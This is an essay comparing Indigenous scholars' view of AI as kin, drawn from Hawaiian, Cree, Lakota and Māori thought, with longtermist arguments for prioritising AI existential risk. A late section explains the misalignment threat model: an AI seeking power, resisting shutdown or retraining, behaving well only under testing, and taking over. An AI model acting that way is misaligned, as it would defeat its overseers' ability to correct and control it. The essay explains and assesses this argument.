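# Indigenous scholars on AI as kin, compared with longtermist AI safety

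## The two Indigenous texts and how they came to be written

Two bodies of writing about artificial intelligence start from different questions and seldom engage with each other. The first centres on two texts by Indigenous scholars, artists and engineers: *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), by Lewis, Arista and colleagues, and the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020). Both texts address what relationship people should have with AI, and base their answers on kinship, place, and duties to ancestors, descendants and non-human beings. The second comes from people who work on AI safety for longtermist reasons. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Above all, these longtermists want to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it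 causes human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. The dispute is partly over which question should come first, and partly over whose wellbeing counts.

### A reply to Joi Ito

The 2018 essay began as a contest entry. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, had published the manifesto *Resisting Reduction* (2017) in the *Journal of Design and Science* and invited essays in response. The manifesto attacked the idea of a technological singularity, the point at which AI overtakes humans through exponential growth and makes everything they have done until then insignificant.

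Ito starts from ecology. Living things trade in many "currencies", molecules that one process releases and another uses, and nature has no single currency into which all the others convert. Human civilisation runs mainly on money and power. Ito blames that narrowness for companies that grow like cancers, without regard to the body around them. Ito also sees belief in the singularity as the same worship of growth applied to computing, a "new religion" for Silicon Valley.

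Ito calls the believers Singularitarians. By Ito's account, they think that the world is knowable and that computers can simulate it, so with enough computing power AI will solve every problem, including how to regulate itself. Ito answers that the start of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and that growth in nature levels off. Ito concedes that not all Singularitarians expect paradise, but says they all expect a "judgment day". This makes the group broad enough to include people who dread superhuman AI, but Ito's description fits them badly, since their dread comes from doubting that a very powerful system would regulate itself.

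Ito proposed "extended intelligence" in place of artificial intelligence. He argued that designers should treat people and machines as one system, work from inside it, and be humble about how much they can control. He wanted them to judge the result by its flourishing, meaning its vigour and health rather than its scale or power.

Lewis and colleagues agreed with much of Ito's manifesto, remarking that Indigenous people had been saying for millennia that everything interconnects, but they objected that Ito still put humans at the centre. Their clearest example is a quotation in which Ito praises the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, for drafting AI guidelines around human wellbeing. The example is weaker than it looks, because the quotation stops before Ito says that human wellbeing is a better goal than *economic impact*. The full sentence appears in *Designing our Complex Future with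 Machines*, the version of the manifesto on Ito's website. Ito also ends with a hope that people will flourish in harmony with nature.

A narrower version of the objection holds up better. Ito asks how humans and machines can form a healthy system, but not what humans might owe the machines. Lewis and colleagues address that question by proposing a "circle of relationships", a network of human and non-human kin to whom people owe respect and reciprocity. They would extend it to everything from robot dogs to strong AI, if anyone builds it, because they fear people will otherwise treat these new beings as tools or slaves. They also criticise the Singularitarians, whom Ito opposed, more harshly than Ito did, seeing "striking parallels" between their habits of mind and the biases of those who colonised North America and the Pacific and enslaved Black people.

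The collaboration started in Honolulu, where Noelani Arista, a Kanaka Maoli (Native Hawaiian) historian at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, had worked on two videogame workshops with Jason Edward Lewis, a media artist and professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal. Arista saw the call for essays and forwarded it. Lewis belongs to the Hawaiian diaspora, was adopted out as an infant, and began a return to Hawaiian culture in 2014. The position paper lists Lewis's nations as Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan, while Davidson (2020), announcing the paper for the Canadian research institute CIFAR, lists only Hawaiian and Samoan. Archer Pechawis, a performance and media artist, writes as a nēhiyaw, a Plains Cree person. Suzanne Kite is a Lakota artist who was a doctoral student at Concordia when the position paper came out. Arista, Pechawis and Kite each wrote a section of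 the essay, drawing on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota ideas of kinship.

Relationality joins the sections. It is the view that relationships constitute beings, knowledge and duties, so the separate individual is not the starting point. Lewis and colleagues quote the Blackfoot philosopher Leroy Little Bear, for whom knowledge *is* the relationship a person has with "all my relations", meaning everything in creation. Relationality also ties knowledge to place. A territory shapes what the people living in it need to know, and Lewis and colleagues decline to rank abstract or general knowledge above knowledge of that kind. This is awkward for an ethics of AI, because companies sell the same system everywhere. They admit that they do not know whether frameworks like theirs can "scale" into general guidelines, and say only that they must try.

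### The Hawaiʻi workshops and the position paper

When CIFAR called for workshop proposals on AI and society, Lewis applied with Angie Abdilla, who runs an Indigenous consultancy in Australia, and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, a Hawaiian researcher at Oxford. They held two workshops on the island of Oʻahu in 2019. Thirty-five people accepted invitations to the first, on 1 and 2 March, among them engineers, artists, neuroscientists, language keepers and policy specialists from Aotearoa (New Zealand), Australia, North America and the Pacific. The organisers wanted an Indigenous majority because they had seen Indigenous views overlooked in "global" policy discussions and preferred that Indigenous people talk among themselves first.

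Their main question was, "from an Indigenous perspective, what should our relationship with AI be?" In an early exercise, participants imagined a gathering of their own community 50 to 100 years ahead and described the object or entity through which its members would interact with AI. Lewis later recalled the group imagining as far as 500 years ahead.

Over two days the participants sorted their notes into seven clusters and then five themes. "Hardware and software sovereignty" means that a community should control the systems it uses to carry out its responsibilities and be able to trust them. "How to build anything ethically" is about designing systems that reflect kinship with non-human entities. Under "language, landscape, and culture", the group asked for AI that helps people care for territory instead of exploiting it. Under "art practice as value practice", artists would show developers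 what Indigenous values might look like in a machine. The last theme, "AI as skabe", uses an Anishinaabe word for a respected helper at ceremonies. The group wanted something between the enslaved androids of *Blade Runner* and the tyrant machines of *Terminator*, with humans and AI caring for each other.

A smaller group came back from 26 May to 2 June for a writing and art residency. Lewis edited the paper, which appeared on 30 January 2020. It has fourteen contributions and is unusual for a work on AI policy. It opens with design guidelines. In an essay, the Māori linguist Hēmi Whaanga asks whether AI will be a revolution for Indigenous peoples or their new coloniser. Five "vignettes" follow, rooted in Anishinaabe, Coquille, Hawaiian and Blackfoot, Lakota, and Basque thought; one is a poem sequence by Lewis about young Hawaiians who grow up alongside three AIs, each built on a different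 model of mind. The last part is about software. An all-Indigenous team spent the residency building Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognises an object and gives the Hawaiian word for it. Michael Running Wolf, one of its engineers, added a short story set in a sovereign Hawaiʻi that requires visitors to carry an AI guide and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour.

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group defines the "protocol" of the title as guidelines for starting, maintaining and changing relationships, whether with people or with animals, rocks and wind. A protocol may govern a formal ceremony or the way a grandchild treats a grandparent, and each community has its own. The group also draws on the word's technical meanings in computing, where protocols are the standards by which machines exchange data, and in the laboratory, where they are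 the steps of an experiment. The laboratory and Indigenous senses came together, it says, when researchers drew on tikanga, Māori customary practice, to work out how to handle human brain tissue. The group argues that technical standards already carry assumptions about proper behaviour, so designers should choose those assumptions knowingly. On this view, developers are building a relationship that they have to look after, even if they think they are building a product.

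Both sets of authors insist that they speak for no community, nor for Indigenous peoples in general. The 2018 essay covers only certain traditions of North America and the Pacific, and its authors deny that any single Indigenous theory of knowledge exists. The working group holds that scholars did violence to distinct cultures by blending them into one "Indigenous perspective", and it printed a deliberately "unruly" collection to avoid doing the same. These disclaimers limit what anyone can conclude from the texts. The working group's organisers chose people with a professional interest in digital technology, and they acknowledge that "many, many voices were not present". Their paper is good evidence of what some thoughtful Indigenous technologists and artists believed in 2019, but not of Indigenous opinion about AI in general.

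### Abundant Intelligences

The workshops led to Abundant Intelligences, a research programme that Lewis and Whaanga direct together. It runs from 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2029 and lists 48 investigators and collaborators in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. Its main grant, from Canada's New Frontiers in Research Fund, is almost C$23 million, according to *Making space for Indigenous AI*, an interview with Lewis in The Eastern Door, the newspaper of the Mohawk community of Kahnawake. Big Island Now's *$17M grant to improve AI through Indigenous knowledge includes UH teams* gives the amount in US dollars.

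The programme has three axes. Researchers on the Integrations axis look for ways to combine Indigenous knowledge with mainstream AI methods, those on the Imaginaries axis work with communities to envision future systems, and those on the Intelligences axis build and test prototypes. Local clusters called pods do most of the work. The Hawaiian pod, for example, is designing decision tools for soil health that combine Hawaiian knowledge of the land with soil science, because existing farm software focuses mostly on yield.

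*Abundant intelligences* (2024), by Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, makes the intellectual case. They write that AI has an "epistemology problem" rather than an "ethics problem": its builders work from too narrow an idea of knowledge and intelligence, and biased systems are one result. Their example is the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals across many environments, which treats intelligence as something an individual has. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez think intelligence arises from an agent's relationships with the culture, land and others around it, so nobody can say what counts as acting intelligently without knowing where the action takes place.

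They also object to the definition's origins. Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 statement by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who ranked racial groups by average IQ in the same text. This argument is weaker than the first, which does not depend on it. A definition can be useful even if its source is objectionable, and Legg and Hutter's contains no claim about race.

The authors say that combining Indigenous knowledge with computing may prove too difficult or may do nothing to change AI in the ways they hope, and that many communities are wary of sharing knowledge with universities and companies at all. "We're not boosters," Lewis told The Eastern Door, explaining that AI is going to happen and that ignoring it would go badly for Indigenous people.

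There are few results so far. In that interview, given after the 2024 paper came out, Lewis described most of the previous year as plumbing, by which he meant hiring staff, writing policies and setting up the pods. In 2026 Mila, the Quebec AI institute, held its second Indigenous AI Gathering, where participants pitched projects such as an oral-health assistant meant to produce data that benefits Indigenous communities. Mila thanks Abundant Intelligences in *Building on Year One* for its part in the event, though the pitches were the participants' own. The programme's timetable emphasises prototypes in its last two years, which begin in March 2027, so a fair test of the "epistemology problem" as an engineering claim is some way off.

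### How far the authors address longtermism

The two Indigenous texts hardly address longtermist AI safety. Neither "longtermism" nor "existential risk" occurs in the 2018 essay, which explicitly opposes Ito's Singularitarians and comes closest to the subject in a remark by Pechawis about rogue AI. Neither term occurs in the position paper's introduction, its guidelines, its account of the workshops or Whaanga's essay. The workshop notes do contain the phrase "AI Safety", glossed as "Responsibility to put things back" without further explanation. Most contrasts between the two literatures therefore come from comparing the texts, and the Indigenous authors have not endorsed those contrasts.

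The 2024 paper comes closer in one sentence, where Lewis and colleagues write that the ideologies driving AI research have historical links to eugenics, political violence and ecological risk. They cite the philosopher Émile Torres and a paper by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, lists them on its page *TESCREAL* as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the summary in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build human-level AI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that its promoters use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups.

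Ozy Brennan replies for the longtermists in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan grants that the seven movements share assumptions that outsiders easily miss, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many people worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan sees the real disagreement as factual: people who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will put AI first, while those who don't will worry more about the climate. Neither side answers the other's main point. Brennan never addresses the charge about eugenics, and a history of eugenics cannot settle whether an AI system could escape human control.

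Brennan also complains that Torres appeals to "Indigenous wisdom" without describing the society it would produce. The complaint is fair, at least for the passages Brennan quotes. It doesn't apply well to Lewis, Kite and the Hua Kiʻi team, who give many specifics about how to build a computer or an app, though seldom about how to run an economy.

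## The case for treating AI as kin

Lewis and colleagues open the 2018 essay with the premise of the whole case: "Man is neither height nor centre of creation." If people already have duties to plants, rocks and rivers, the practical question is how to behave towards a new kind of being. They take their standard from the Dakota philosopher Vine Deloria Jr., for whom respect involves both the self-discipline to act responsibly towards other forms of life and the effort to make covenants with them on terms that suit both sides. Arista, Pechawis and Kite each apply this to AI from a different tradition, and they disagree more than the essay's shared title suggests.

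### Land that feeds people

Arista starts with the Hawaiian story of Hāloa. Wākea, the sky father, and his daughter Hoʻohōkūikalani had a stillborn child, Hāloa. Kalo (taro), the staple food of Hawaiians, grew from his body after it was planted in the earth. A second child took his name, and the elder brother has fed the younger and all the generations since. Taro is therefore family, so Hawaiians still avoid arguing at meals when there is poi (pounded taro).

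The Hawaiian word for land is ʻāina. Arista respells it ʻĀIna, with "AI" in capitals, and suggests that people treat AI as they would everything that nourishes and supports them. She judges whether they are doing this well by the standard of pono, which means correct, balanced and beneficial. Pono measures the health of land and people together, and Arista says nobody can sensibly reduce it to a single number or to the benefit of individuals. A system that made its users richer while its data centres drained the local river would fail this standard.

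Arista thinks present AI fails too, because its makers imagine it as a tool or slave that adds to their own wealth and mana (power, life force or prestige). This unbalances relations among people as well as between people and machines. A reader who doubts that AI has any inner life can still accept this part of the argument, because it concerns who gains power over whom. The comparison with land is harder to accept as a description of today's AI, since taro has fed Hawaiians for centuries and companies build much of today's AI for other ends. The comparison works better as a goal, which is to build AI that nourishes a community and then to look after that AI.

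Arista also expects people to learn from AI, as a teacher learns from students. In a 2022 interview on the podcast The Good Robot, *Jason Edward Lewis on Indigenous Work in AI*, Lewis recalls a knowledge keeper who compared the patterns machine learning finds to those a person sees in a vision. The knowledge keeper was excited that machines would see things he couldn't.

### Wahkohtowin and the guests who refused

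Pechawis writes about wahkohtowin, the Plains Cree idea of kinship within and beyond the immediate family. The Cree language divides everything into animate and inanimate, without ranking one above the other. A thing can change category, as a toy does when a child plays with it and it becomes animate. A record player is animate, but a record, a radio and a television are not. Everything in both categories has a place in the circle of kinship, so a machine doesn't have to count as alive to be a relative.

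When Pechawis asked the Cree language keeper Keith Goulet whether Cree people would accept AI as kin, Goulet began with how they would address it. A younger AI would be *nisîmis* ("my younger brother or sister"), and an older one could be *nimis* ("my older sister"). Asked about his own circle, Goulet said "yes, but with a proviso", and added that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

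The proviso addresses the worry that calling a chatbot a relative puts it on a level with a child. But it also leaves it largely unclear how people should treat AI. If AI is kin in the way a giraffe is, people owe it something, but Goulet doesn't say how much, or whether they may sell it, copy it or switch it off.

Goulet thought many Cree people would flatly refuse to accept AI. Pechawis had already met similar resistance at a dinner party he and his wife gave in early 2018 for mostly Native friends from several nations. Most guests opposed the idea of AI as kin, some vehemently. One explained by email that people had already advanced AI as "exploitative, capitalist technology".

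Pechawis calls these fears well grounded, yet believes that Cree understanding "tells us these machines are our kin" and that people should imagine the relationship from love instead of fear. This doesn't really answer the guest, who objected to who makes AI and why. His practical proposal, that Indigenous people could build their own AI with programming languages grounded in their own concepts, comes closer. But he concedes that Indigenous people are about 5% of the population in Canada and 2% in the United States, so even at best they would make a tiny fraction of the world's AI. He also hopes that self-aware AIs will be curious enough to learn Indigenous languages, and that some communities might invite them to ceremonies.

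A common complaint is now that AI uses people's ideas and creations without their consent. Sinclair (2026), in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, calls AI "basically theft" for this reason. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who explores a Māori view of information as a living treasure with its own life force and ancestry. In this view, people look after information but do not own it. Craig extends kinship to the data and concludes that Māori should keep it from big technology companies. Relational thinking can thus lead someone to guard against AI as easily as to welcome it.

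Evidence from Australia supports the same conclusion. For *Relational Futures*, Carlson and Worrell surveyed 36 people and held yarning circles, a form of group conversation, with 22 participants to learn how Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people see AI. Many had limited trust in it and were willing to refuse it, though they didn't reject technology outright. *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'* (Carlson and Worrell, 2026) describes how the researchers showed participants a picture of an "AI Elder" who might advise on culture. Participants bluntly asked who the Elder would speak for and answer to, and how it could have any real relationship with a community. Carlson and Worrell conclude that AI cannot carry obligations or be in relationship as an Elder is. According to a summary in *Been briefed* (elliottbledsoe.wtf, 2026), their report also warns of AI's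 "false relationality", which conflicts with values grounded in kinship.

The study is small and its findings are preliminary. It also tested AI in a very demanding role. A community comes to trust an Elder's authority over many years, whereas Goulet's younger sibling would have everything to learn, so a person could consistently reject AI as an Elder and accept it as a younger sibling. The Basque scholar Michelle Lee Brown's contribution to the position paper comes closer to an acceptable AI elder. Brown designed a virtual-reality eel that teaches only at the right phase of the moon and only in Basque, so that players have to go elsewhere to understand what they heard. Brown specifies whose eels these are and which coastal province's customs they follow, which helps establish who the elder speaks for but not who holds it to account.

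Accountability is the hardest problem for the kinship view. A company can rewrite an AI overnight but not a taro plant, which weakens the possible defense that Hawaiians call taro a brother without holding it to account. GTDF, a collective inspired by the 2018 essay, took in ChatGPT as a member and named it Aiden. OpenAI, which owns ChatGPT, decides how Aiden will change and whether it will continue to exist. The collective can meet its own obligations in the relationship, but it can't make OpenAI meet any in return. In *Relational Futures*, Carlson and Worrell recommend clear limits on AI in care and other relational settings, with humans remaining accountable.

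### Stones, mines and consciousness

Kite argues that people can't form relationships with AI until they have some account of who can be a relative, and Lakota thought already has a broad one that includes animals, spirits, trees, weather, weapons and rocks. The Lakota word *wakȟáŋ* means sacred, or that which cannot be understood. Kite quotes the Oglala holy man George Sword, who saw it as the basis of kinship among humans and between humans and non-humans.

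Kite's main example is stones. Her grandfather, Standing Cloud, called the stones in his hand ancestors who would speak through him and who wanted to help people. AI consists of minerals as well as code, so Kite says that anyone who forms a relationship with AI also forms one with the stones and the mines they came from, and in her view being polite to a chatbot is no use if the person ignores those mines.

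Kite says that Lakota thought makes it irrelevant whether an AI must be conscious to be kin, and that she is not arguing about which entities are intelligent enough to deserve a relationship. Breath and spirit come from a powerful entity called Tákuškaŋškaŋ. People can draw out the spirits in things but cannot create them, so engineers will never bring a machine to life as they do in science fiction, though the machine may already contain spirits that came from elsewhere.

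This answer claims that stones and many other non-humans have an inner life, in which case AI may well have one too. It also claims that people should act well towards non-humans without first testing for an inner life. Readers outside Lakota tradition will find the second claim easier to accept, but it gives them no way to rank conflicting duties, for instance when money could go either to preserving an old AI system or to cleaning up a mine. Kite would look to her community's protocol for guidance, while people without one would have to work out their own.

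Her co-authors don't all share her position. Pechawis assumes for the sake of argument that strong AI will be conscious, and wonders whether a self-aware machine would automatically gain a spirit. Lewis told The Good Robot that Kite says all stones can speak, though only some will speak to you, but that in other traditions stones "aren't really our relations". The authors agree that conscious machines are a long way off, and none of them says respect for AI should wait until then.

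### The argument against slavery

All three sections contribute to an argument about slavery. Kite states it most strongly, writing that if a view of the world permits the enslavement of even one object, "no entity can escape enslavement". The argument is roughly that a society divides the world into beings to which it owes a relationship and things it may use as it likes. Powerful people usually decide which are which, and they have abused that power before, as when scientists and preachers declared Indigenous people non-human. A society that wants to be sure of enslaving nobody should therefore give up the category of mere tools, and it should certainly not design AI to fill it.

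The history is sound, but the conclusion goes further than the history supports. Societies abolished slavery while still regarding objects such as hammers as tools. Abolitionists insisted that enslaved people were people, and didn't need to argue that everything else deserved a relationship too. Kite could reply that enslaved people's ability to speak and suffer didn't protect them, so a test based on such abilities is only as good as the people who apply it. That is true, but kinship has the same weakness, because powerful people can deny that someone is a relative.

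Kite's argument is more plausible because it doesn't rule out using things. Lakota people cut willows and kill buffalo, and they give something in return. She objects to use without any return, which she traces to a Western habit of treating both humans and non-humans as resources to exploit.

A narrower version of the case concerns AI's effect on people and requires no claims about hammers. Lewis and colleagues write that treating anything human-like as a slave debases every human relationship it touches, including those of the supposed master. If so, a machine that talks like a person and always obeys could make its owner treat other people worse, whether or not the machine feels anything. Researchers could test this psychological claim, but the essay supports it only with history. Notes from the 2019 workshops also record a concern that, if people embrace AI companions, elders might end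 up talking only to non-human stand-ins.

### What this would ask of a designer

The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group turned these ideas into seven guidelines, which it labelled version 1 and left unranked. It wrote them for anyone who develops AI with Indigenous communities, and thought they would be useful elsewhere.

- Locality: design each system with a specific community, so that it can help care for that community and still connect to the wider world.
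- Relationality and reciprocity: make it a primary goal to encode how humans and non-humans depend on each other. AI systems belong to the circle of relationships too, and each community decides on their place in it.
- Responsibility, relevance and accountability: answer first to the community the system serves.
- Governance from Indigenous protocols: use these protocols as the foundation for rules on the use, role and rights of AI.
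- The cultural nature of computing: recognise one's own cultural assumptions, watch for the biases they bring and make room for other frameworks.
- Ethical design of the "extended stack": judge the whole system by the standard of doing no harm, from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth.
- Data sovereignty: let communities control how anyone collects, analyses and uses their data.

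The guidelines on accountability and bias would fit in most codes of AI ethics, but those on rights for AI and on mining go further, and the one on locality conflicts with selling one general model everywhere. In 2018 Lewis was unsure whether such frameworks could scale, but by 2022 he was describing scale as part of the problem. He told The Good Robot that good technology responds to local conditions, and that systems built for hundreds of millions of users had overwritten much that local communities care about. He said this was "not a Luddite argument", because most of the people he talks to want to use these tools and eventually build their own. That is a good answer for a community that can build its own small system, but it offers much less guidance on the large models that most people use, whose makers have no single community to answer to.

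Kite shows what the guidelines might mean for hardware. Her essay for the working group includes a protocol for building a computer in a "Good Way", the Lakota expression for acting ethically. She wrote the protocol with her cousin Corey Stover and her aunt Melita Stover Janis. She sets the steps for building a sweat lodge beside those for building a machine to house an AI.

A lodge builder first apprentices by keeping the fire at other people's ceremonies. The computer builder studies with knowledge keepers who understand computing, ethics and mining. Both must then identify a need and everyone with a stake in the result. For the computer, Kite's list includes the communities the raw materials come from, the materials themselves, the environment around them, and the people who will make and use the device.

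The materials come next. A person who cuts the sixteen willows for a lodge offers tobacco in exchange, or a piece of hair if they have none. Kite asks what mining companies offer to the earth and to the people whose land they dig up. She would start with paying the people fair wages and restoring the land to health. She also wants research into computers made without newly mined material. Stover's rule for lodges is to take nothing that can't be replaced in a reasonable time, and to look elsewhere instead of "decimating an entire family of willows".

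Lodge builders pray as they tie the poles into an eight-pointed star. Kite suggests that a circuit's layout could likewise have a meaning as well as a function. The computer's makers arrange its processor and memory with the care that a Fire Keeper takes with the lodge fire. Singers waking the spirits of the stones correspond to a programmer starting the code, and their songs correspond to algorithms. The makers then name the computer and announce it to everyone with a stake in it. They stay responsible for it until the end of its life, so they design it for repair and reuse.

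Some of these pairings, such as songs with algorithms, are loose analogies. Kite also admits that parts of the plan are impossible today and that others would require technology companies to change radically. Secular campaigners also make many of her practical demands, including fair wages and the right to repair. The lodge adds an order of work in which the builder learns, shows a need and decides what to give back before taking anything, and ought to stop if any of these steps fails.

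The protocol is weakest on need, where a decision to stop would matter most. A lodge builder has to point to people who need purification, prayer or medicine. Kite's only answer to why anyone needs the computer is that it will host an AI in an object made in a Good Way. She assumes the AI itself is needed, and Pechawis's dinner guests would surely have wanted to start by asking whether it is.

### Ancestors and descendants

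The circle of relationships also extends to future generations. Arista writes that Hawaiian governance traditionally aimed at health and abundance for present and future generations. Lewis gives the same aim to AKO-akamai, one of the three imaginary AIs in his poem sequence for the position paper. AKO-akamai assumes that there is abundance, and its first duty is to preserve it for those who come later.

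The philosopher Krushil Watene explains more fully than either of them why people owe this to descendants, although her subject is justice between generations, not AI. Her *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice* starts from whakapapa, a Māori word that literally means to place in layers. It refers to a system of relationships that goes back to the origins of the universe and forward as far as anyone can imagine. Relatives in this system include people, animals, land, waterways, knowledge and practices.

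Watene then discusses a Pacific saying that people walk backwards into the future. The past lies in front of them, where they can see it, and the future is behind their backs. People who face their ancestors see what those ancestors hoped for and where they failed. They also have to face each other, because they have inherited the same injustices and damaged land. And they take on a responsibility to remake the world for later generations, who will one day look back at them.

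Discussions of future generations often begin with their powerlessness, since they have to live with whatever people do now. Watene points out that people alive today also depend on their descendants. They hope for a world they will never see, and only their descendants can bring it about or decide how to remember them. This power is limited, because descendants can condemn a dead polluter but can't undo the pollution, and a polluter who doesn't care about being remembered has nothing to fear from them. Inheritance is a firmer basis for the duty to future generations. People who received land, language and knowledge from earlier generations should pass them on in good condition, however many descendants there turn out to be.

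Under the "seven generations" principle, people weigh a decision against its effects seven generations ahead. Snelgar (2026), in *We are all ancestors-in-training*, credits it to the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy of six nations also known as the Iroquois, and finds the same idea in whakapapa. The principle is not the basis of the two texts on AI. The 2018 essay never mentions it, but Kite and Stover invoke it in the position paper as a Lakota view, and Kite says that her protocols should serve for seven generations of AI.

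Watene's most concrete example of restraint for the sake of later generations is rāhui, a temporary ban on using a place or resource. Māori communities have closed fishing grounds when they saw that a species needed time to recover. To protect kauri trees from a deadly disease, the tribal community Te Kawerau ā Maki restricted access to the Waitākere forest. The people who impose a rāhui bear some of the hardship it causes. Watene thinks restoring the natural world will probably take temporary restrictions of this kind on a global scale, together with permanent legal protection, such as the 2014 act that gave legal rights to Te Urewera, a forested area. In her fishing example, people notice the damage while the stock can still recover. This kind of restraint would be much harder to use against a disaster that came without warning or that nobody could reverse.

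## The longtermist case for putting AI catastrophe first

Longtermists worry most about disasters that nobody could reverse. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, 80,000 Hours argues that humanity's first priority should be to survive, because a civilisation that lasts can still solve its other problems. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill quantify this argument in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They claim that in the most important decisions people now face, the best options are very nearly the best for the far future, and do most of their good there. They count the far future as starting about a century after the decision. A later version of the paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad, but the figures that follow are from 2021.

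### Three premises and a sum

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill reduces the case to three claims: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and people alive now can improve future lives.

On the first claim, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens. The longtermist argument needs this premise, because even a small annual discount on later wellbeing would defeat it. At 0.01% a year, the interests of people today would count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people in a million years. The philosopher Stefan Riedener, a critic of strong longtermism, gives an example against such discounting in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*. He imagines that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. Nobody would have less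 reason to buy a present for a partner's birthday "tomorrow", even though the birthday would be a thousand years away.

For the second claim, Greaves and MacAskill offer three estimates of the expected number of future people. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century. The middle estimate is 10¹⁸. Their main estimate, 10²⁴, allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so the largest scenarios account for most of the total. A 0.01% chance that biological humanity fills the Milky Way would add 10³² lives to the expected number.

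The third claim is the least obvious, since the effects of most acts fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world can enter states that last. Extinction is the clearest example, and an act that makes it less likely has effects that don't fade.

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts on how such calculations go wrong, opens with the best-known example, from a 2013 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If a billion people are alive at any time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is therefore worth 100 million lives in expectation.

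Greaves and MacAskill compare ways of spending $100. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 spent on them saves 0.025 lives. The table gives their estimates of the expected number of lives that $100 would add or save if spent on the far future instead.

| Spending | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
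| Health systems that can resist pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets on every estimate, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, well below the 1% to 10% that experts tended to give. They guess that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes, and admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such figures.

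### Why AI in particular

The argument for singling out AI starts with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Whatever those goals are, more money, computing power and influence would probably help the system achieve them, and it can't achieve them if someone switches it off or retrains it. A system that plans well enough would therefore have a reason to gain power and resist correction, and perhaps to behave well while people are testing it. Bostrom's toy example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would have no hostility toward humans, but they would be obstacles to that goal.

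Greaves and MacAskill add that an AI as capable as a human could design better versions of itself and soon far surpass people, so it would probably succeed in taking over. Its rule could last as long as civilisation does, because software can copy itself, doesn't age and could monitor all of society. They also describe a route to permanent loss without misalignment, in which an authoritarian government gets superintelligent AI first, uses an AI police force and army to make rebellion impossible, and hands power to an AI built to preserve the leader's ideology.

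This argument shows that power would be useful to a misaligned system, but not that developers will build one that pursues its goals so single-mindedly or that people would fail to stop it. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord calls an AI seizing control the most plausible existential risk from AI, but notes that experts disagree about which AI threat is greatest.

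*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest recent review of the evidence. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the review found that AI systems had become better at operating autonomously and that a risk of losing control of them remained. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* highlights the finding that tests before release don't always predict how a system behaves in use. This matters to the longtermist case because a misaligned system might pass its tests. But tests also fail for more ordinary reasons, so the finding is evidence of weak safeguards, not of hidden goals.

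In July 2026, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed methods for assessing loss-of-control risk among the field's research priorities. Experts evidently take the danger seriously, though its place on a research agenda doesn't show how likely it is.

### What if the danger never passes?

Bostrom assumes in his sum that if humanity gets through the present danger, it will probably go on to have its long future. Many longtermists also think that existential risk is high. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that these two beliefs are in tension.

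Suppose every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and if that risk recurs every century, the future is worth 5v. Eliminating this century's risk raises the figure to 6v. The gain is v, the value of one century, because the survivors face the same risk again in the next century.

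Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable strengthens the case for reducing risk less than one might expect. If value grows with the square of time and the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 4.5v. If the risk is 0.2% per century, the same proportional cut is worth nearly 50,000v. The case for protecting the future is therefore strongest for people who think the future is already fairly safe.

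Thorstad's model greatly reduces the estimate in the AI row of the table. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, spending $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion. If a century contains ten billion lives and r is one in six, that reduction is worth about 0.06 lives instead of a trillion. This is still about twice as good as spending the $100 on bednets, but the estimate depends on a guess that could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

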